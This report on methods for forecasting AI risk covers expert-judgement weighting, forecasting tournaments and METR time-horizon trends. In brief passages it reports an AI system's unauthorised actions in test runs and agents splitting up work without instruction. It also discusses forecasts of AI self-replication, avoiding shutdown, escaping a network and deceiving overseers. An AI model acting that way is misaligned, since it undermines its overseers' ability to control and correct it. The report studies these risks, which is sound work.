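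In the simplest version that Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. If the overconfident expert typically gave the narrow range and the well-calibrated expert the wide one, the well-calibrated expert would still get about twelve times as much weight. Analysts also usually give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

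The last step is to combine the experts' distributions. Averaging the end points of their ranges is a common shortcut, but it gives bad results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution that extends from 0 to 11 and preserves the disagreement.

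Averaging the experts' medians instead of combining their distributions also makes the central estimate worse. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the combined distributions had medians quite close to the true answer.

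### Whether the weights help

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts would fail the calibration test at the 5% level. An analyst who accepts one expert's 90% range as stated is therefore likely to be overconfident. This result does not show whether weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally.

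Testing performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them unfairly favours those weights, as the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008. When he held some questions back in a small set of studies, performance weights had no clear advantage. Cooke and colleagues later ran a larger test of this kind, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the combined distribution. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 with ten questions.

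Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, as calibration was worse on average, with a score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had found a similar trade-off in 33 of these studies. Performance weights roughly doubled the information, but their calibration on the held-back questions was only about three quarters of that for equal weights.

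For a single best estimate, how analysts combine the experts' answers matters more than how they weight them. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as combining their whole distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions. Performance weights reduce the error by only about another tenth.

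Critics have also suggested that some experts score well by luck, or because others were tired or distracted. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences between experts were just noise, about two of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty, although in about a fifth of the studies the differences might well be noise.

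The weights for a particular panel can still be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Seven of the experts could get anything from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which 13 questions set the weights. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method but not any specific set of weights. Cooke invented the method and helped run the main tests of it, though he has published the data so that others can repeat them.

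A more serious limitation is that all these tests compare performance on some seed questions with performance on others. They show that an expert who does well on one set of questions will probably do well on similar ones, but not that the same expert will be good at judging something of a different kind, such as the behaviour of an ice sheet a century from now.

### Panels that represent a range of opinion

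In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150, which assessed five American nuclear plants. The assessment required probabilities for events that nobody had observed at full scale, such as molten fuel breaking out of the reactor vessel and heating the air in the containment building. Reviewers of an earlier draft had criticised its informal use of opinion, so the NRC set up panels of specialists from universities, industry and the national laboratories.

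On every panel, the specialists first trained in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, then heard presentations on each issue, did their own analyses and met again to discuss their reasoning. Each specialist then gave a distribution in a private interview, so that nobody had to defend a number in front of colleagues. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and did not score anyone on seed questions.

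For the Peach Bottom plant, some of the specialists thought molten fuel was almost certain to spread across the floor and melt through the containment's steel wall, while others thought this almost impossible. The average of such opinions lies near the middle, at a probability few of the specialists would have given. Later research found that a layer of water on the floor made failure of the wall very unlikely. The panel was most useful for identifying the physical question that researchers needed to answer.

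When experts are given equal weight, one expert can greatly shift the average, as happened in a study of earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. For some sites, their average estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten, although their medians were much closer. One expert on ground motion had greatly raised the laboratory's averages.

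A committee led by Robert Budnitz, who had helped review the *Reactor Safety Study*, examined the discrepancy and reported in 1997. It blamed the discrepancy largely on procedure rather than scientific disagreement, and recommended that studies aim to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of informed technical opinion. Under its most elaborate procedure, a facilitator makes the experts explain and challenge each other's models. Each expert then has to assess all the evidence in the field instead of promoting a favourite theory. The facilitator can weight the experts unequally if equal weights would let one opinion distort the result.

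Summarizing expert opinion faithfully is a reasonable aim when a regulator needs to know what specialists believe and few relevant seed questions exist. But the summary will include any error that most of the experts share. Before Three Mile Island, engineers largely agreed that operators would not turn off working pumps, so a panel that represented their views perfectly would have been wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

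Forecasters have tried to represent and test opinion about AI. The largest early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on risks to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other.

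The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Opinions varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but reported that few people changed their minds.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers and can serve as a set of seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

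| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But faster general progress in AI raised all four scores, so the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

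The forecasters were not cautious about every technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts did worse on that question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

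The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would indicate whose long-term estimates to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and the risk they assigned to AI. Weighting participants by performance, as Cooke's method does, would therefore have had little systematic effect on the estimate of extinction risk.

This is less surprising because benchmark questions test forecasters' judgement only about when abilities will arrive, not about whether those abilities will then cause harm. Two people could give the same date for AI winning a gold medal in mathematics and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability that such a system would escape human control.

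### Which way later forecasts went wrong

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, how AI might change the risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic. The participants thought the annual risk would rise several times over if an AI model matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected it to take years for a model to reach that level, but researchers who tested existing models found that one already had.

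This error is more informative than a missed benchmark because the participants had estimated in advance how much the ability would raise the risk. By their own reasoning, the higher risk estimate already applied when they gave the lower one. Their estimate of the increase remains untested, though, and could be too high or too low.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI researchers, industry specialists, economists, policy experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible in a single median.

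LEAP's panel has mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, it forecast the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 was also too low.

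*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several sets of forecasts with what happened. As a LEAP panellist, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

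A few forecasts overestimated AI progress. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's group. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. The pattern of underestimation therefore applies to AI's capabilities, but less clearly to its effects on the world.

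In a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens by then, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by 2035 for the experts. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and many of these events would not involve autonomous AI acting against human wishes.

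The panel gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years:

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are more useful than a single figure because they show how much depends on the speed of progress. If a panel has underestimated that speed, a reader can give more weight to the rapid scenario without rejecting the panel's views on harm. That correction would raise the estimate for 2100 by at most a factor of five. It would not correct any error in the 10% estimate, which nobody has tested.

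### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to using these probabilities to justify restrictions on people's freedom. A government owes the public an explanation for such restrictions, and in their view the forecasters cannot supply one.

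They consider three possible sources for an explanation. The first is past cases, but we can learn little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is theory, but no theory is good enough to calculate the risk. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can use thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics to estimate how often a large one will occur. The third is the forecasters' own judgement, but the explanations from the 2022 tournament did not persuade them that forecasters had any special knowledge or models.

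A good track record might justify trusting a forecaster's judgement without an explanation, as it does in geopolitics. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting scores barely penalise people for exaggerating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never go below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under the logarithmic scoring rule.

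An analyst can test an expert's calibration at low probabilities by examining those forecasts separately. If the expert gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that 1% was too high. The harder problem is finding 300 independent events that resemble losing control of AI. Good calibration on 300 unlikely election results would be only weak evidence of good calibration on that risk.

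Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, which may push uncertain forecasters towards the higher end of their range. The selection effect is plausible, but the scoring effect is not necessarily a bias. If a forecaster's uncertainty is lopsided, as it was in Rasmussen's study, the higher figure may be the average, which is the right figure for calculating expected harm.

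The reply *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer than words such as "negligible". In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, where Hickman worked, gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides of the question. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class, but wars are much more common than extinctions.

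Hickman also argues that stating probabilities shows what would change someone's mind. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off American electricity for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The mistake supports her general point, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called everything "very unlikely".

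Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. If no one can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom should bear the burden of proof, but that is a political principle and does not make the risk smaller.

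Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts much of the criticism but wants better numbers instead of none. He proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% probability might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which implies firm evidence that a catastrophe will probably not happen, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which implies almost no evidence either way. A policymaker might fund research in the second case but not in the first.

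Lohn's method shows ignorance that a single probability hides. But it adds no evidence, and a triplet is harder to score against what later happens. Someone choosing between two policies still has to decide how much weight to give the part labelled ignorance.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither 3% nor 0.38% is precise enough for a cost-benefit calculation whose answer depends on the difference, but their argument doesn't show that the true risk is small. They would rather have forecasters predict specific AI milestones, where skill can be measured, and that advice has partly worked. Forecasters have since learned that they expected milestones to arrive later than they did, which they could not have learned from questions about extinction.

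### Finding questions that test the right judgement

Cooke's model needs seed questions close enough to the target that skill at one suggests skill at the other. For dangerous AI autonomy, the easiest questions to score are about benchmarks, revenue and release dates, but the most important uncertainties are about how AI systems and people will behave in a situation that has not happened. Smaller asteroid impacts help in estimating the risk of a catastrophic one, but an AI catastrophe has no equivalent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extending a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low extinction risk, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

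Writing a question that is both important and possible to score is hard even without this problem. LEAP wanted to know whether experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030. People might still disagree in 2030 about whether progress had been rapid, so the survey asked what percentage of the panel would say so then. The average answer was 23%, and an early version of the report presented it as though it concerned progress itself. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the two can differ considerably. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel's most common answer would be "rapid" 90% of the time if progress was rapid and 20% of the time if it was not. The chance of that answer is then

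0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

LEAP's question was about a percentage of panellists, which adds a further complication, and at least one superforecaster misread it. The institute corrected the report but defended using questions it could score.

Another approach is to ask people who disagree which near-term events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, including a "concerned" group that gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a "sceptical" group that gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants expected the answer to even a top question to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.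 Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after such abilities appeared.

Those later steps depend heavily on governments, companies and public opinion, and forecasters who understand the technology may not be good at predicting them. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives the example of Kokotajlo's 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions held up well, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. An analyst who gave Kokotajlo's judgement a high weight because of the technical predictions would have no good reason to give the same weight to his forecast of how quickly a government would respond to an escaped AI system.

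AI could answer many more seed questions than a human panel. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But like the humans, they forecast AI itself poorly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), the kind an event tree requires. Its researchers are now testing such forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game that they can replay from the same point with one thing changed. This gives them as many known answers as they want, but about a world much simpler than ours.

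For a more direct source, Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe the experiment that would answer the real question if anyone could run it, and then look for similar experiments that researchers have done but not published. AI companies and government institutes hold many such results. Before AISI published its report on the July incident, it could have asked experts how many of its 43 runs involved unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and how long staff took to notice. The answer to the first question was 9, so an expert whose 90% range was 0 to 4 would have been wrong. Ten or fifteen questions like these would be enough to identify badly overconfident experts.

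Such questions would test judgement about how agents behave and how well people supervise them, which benchmark scores do not. An analyst could reasonably use the resulting expert weights to estimate how often a current model will break its rules or how quickly a company will detect it. The weights would be much less useful for judging whether anyone could contain a system that was better than its overseers at hiding and planning, because every seed question would come from a case in which people eventually regained control.

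## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters can use the same rule for an ability that no system has yet. They choose a quantity that rises as systems become more capable, measure it on a series of existing systems and fit a line to the results. They then decide what level would count as the new ability and find the date when the line reaches it. For autonomous work, the best-known quantity is the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete.

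### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measurements for most of 2026 used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a clear goal, and a program checks the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. METR uses estimates for tasks without a reliable human time.

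An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7 would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be about 15 minutes.

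A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average over different tasks. When OpenAI's GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always completed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

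The method depends on human working time being a good guide to a task's difficulty for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that working time strongly predicted AI success on this kind of task. Models of the time almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, but rarely completed ones that took more than about four hours.

### How fast the horizon doubles

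The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this graph means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR revised its tasks and estimates in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in the November update as about 3.6 months.

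| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| January revision, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January revision, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| January revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November update | about 110 days | 10 times |

The choice of tasks explains some of these differences. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The drop from 131 to 110 days in November is smaller than the difference between the two task sets, so it could come from the new tasks rather than from faster progress.

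The 89-day figure is the least reliable of the four because it is based on only about two years of models, and METR gave no interval for it. Extrapolating it over two years gives about 300-fold growth, compared with 13-fold for the trend since 2019. No statistical rule determines how many years of data to include. A long period averages out noise, but it also includes models that companies built with older training methods.

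### When an agent might do a month's work

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an agent will have a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The time needed is

days = doubling time × log₂(167 / 12) = doubling time × 3.8

This gives about 500 days at a doubling time of 131 days, which puts the date in June 2027. With a doubling time of 196 days, it gives about 750 days, or February 2028.

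The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Days to one month, doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 66 hours | 175 | 260 |
| 12 hours | 500 | 750 |
| 5.3 hours | 650 | 975 |

Uncertainty about the starting point alone gives the faster forecast a range of about 475 days. Uncertainty about the doubling time since 2023 gives it a range of only about 200 days, from 410 to 610. The date is still less uncertain than the horizon itself because the horizon grows exponentially. A tenfold error in the horizon moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the faster rate.

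Measuring newer models soon became harder. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update could measure longer horizons. According to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week.

That result fits the faster trend better. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 131 days, it would have been about 37 hours in early September and 55 by the time METR published the update on 20 November. The 196-day trend gives 25 and 33 hours for the same dates. But the February figure was so uncertain that many other trends would also fit. From 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away, or seven to nine months at the faster rates, so the forecast of mid-2027 had barely changed.

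### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance that the longest horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours.

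About five weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That was still below Cotra's forecast range, but ten months of the year remained. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on this kind of task, if anyone could measure it.

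The November result of about 40 hours was above Cotra's January median, near the top of her January range, and well below her March guess. The January error came mostly from her choice of trend. If she had started from the same five hours but used the 131-day doubling time that METR published later that month, she would have predicted about 42 hours. Her March guess required the horizon to double roughly every 100 days from February. One surprising model had led her to expect faster growth than METR then measured, although companies may have had stronger unreleased models.

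### Testing the measurements

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. The paper replaces this assumption with a flexible curve and estimates each task's difficulty from how all the systems performed on it.

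They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost steadily with the logarithm of task length. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

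The analysis also shows why repeating a task adds little information. An agent got the same result on every attempt at 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Most of the information comes from the number of different tasks, and METR had only 31 that took people eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

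Errors in the human times affect the slope of the trend less than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failed human attempts and the uncertainty in each task's length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift a forecast by about five months. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, every horizon rises by that factor and the slope doesn't change.

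An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its longest tasks to its best engineers. An average engineer would then need longer than the recorded times, so recent models' true horizons would be longer and growth would be faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

METR has found similar problems in its own analysis. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' horizons by less. In a list of limitations, METR (2026) also warned that its 80% horizons are not independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If an agent improves on its hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon.

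### What happens beyond the longest task

None of these tests shows whether the trend will stay exponential. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's results. They matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no sign of growth levelling off. These are good reasons to use an exponential for the next few doublings, but growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at the start.

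The meaning of a time horizon may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data they used. If difficulty rises slowly, an agent that can do a week's work might need little extra ability to do a month's.

Cotra argues that if AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might together finish work of any length. Several people can hardly share the work of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person a year usually consists of many smaller pieces. Some agents might manage such a project while others did the pieces.

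She thinks this probably won't work fully, since people on a long project rely on a shared understanding they never write down. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already divided up work without anyone telling them to, so a forecast based on single agents could predict slower progress than groups of agents will make.

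METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one long task, even if an agent solves them all in a row. To extend the graph to tasks of a month or a year, METR therefore has to find work that people can't easily divide, and there may not be much of it.

### Tasks that need judgement

Developers can train models through trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs. Progress may be slower where nobody can check the answer quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on a machine-learning test that gave models no outside tools, although it had too little early data to be sure.

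METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models' judgement is improving too, but the rate is hard to measure without a scale like working time.

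Results from real work are also lower. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published more detailed data on its agents' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models efficiently. On this evidence, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research was two to four hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

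Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons at 80% success and finds a much larger gap. He estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times the one Google measured. His estimate for the best model in September was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure was about 12 minutes.

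Naam discusses the objection that impossible tasks could explain part of this gap. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon will be very short however capable it is. The comparison at 50% success is less sensitive to this problem and still shows a gap of 10 to 20 times. METR's 40 hours is therefore a poor starting point for forecasting when agents will do a month of ordinary research.

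A constant gap of 10 to 20 times would only delay the forecast by 12 to 19 months, which is 3.3 to 4.3 doublings at 110 to 131 days each. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If the slower growth continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so a few difficult projects could have had a large effect on the growth Naam describes.

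METR found exponential growth similar to its original trend in several other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. A critic quoted by Transformer, a newsletter about AI, replied that many of the tests in those fields also use guessed human times and artificial tasks, and that companies train their models to do well on all of them. If the tests share these faults, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be.

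Success is easier to check for some components of dangerous AI autonomy than for others. An agent that tries to break into a server or rent a computer quickly finds out whether it has succeeded. METR's trend is probably a better guide to these abilities than to the ability to deceive overseers for months, where an agent may get little feedback until someone catches it.

### Sudden jumps

A smooth trend in average performance can hide a sudden change in one ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, and accuracy began to rise sharply only at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests of smaller models would give no warning.

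Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, gradual improvement on each one produces a sudden rise in the score:

| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
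|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

More than 92% of the claimed jumps in capability in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. Researchers also found that small models did better than chance when tested on enough questions to detect it. By the rule of three, a score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

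This helps forecasters, because they can track success on each step long before an agent completes the whole task. The jumps can still be dangerous. Escaping from a company's network is also a task without partial credit, and an agent that improves from 80% to 95% on each of ten necessary steps would become more than five times as likely to escape.

OpenAI tested this kind of forecast when it developed GPT-4. It correctly predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But its 2023 report also described a reasoning test on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

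Researchers have also expected jumps that did not happen. In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that a large increase in trial-and-error training would soon produce a time horizon of eight hours. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the doubling time fell from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days by August 2025, but that there had been no very large jump. GPT-5's time horizon was then a little over two hours.

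Claude Mythos Preview was a clearer departure from the trend. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

An error of seven months is modest in a forecast several years ahead, but serious for a company that plans to finish its safeguards just before the trend reaches a dangerous level. If a time horizon that doubles every 131 days jumped seven months ahead of trend, it would be about three times as long as expected. A developer that wants to allow for one jump of this size therefore has to set its early-warning threshold at least seven months of trend growth below the dangerous level, though one case can't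 show how large the next jump might be.

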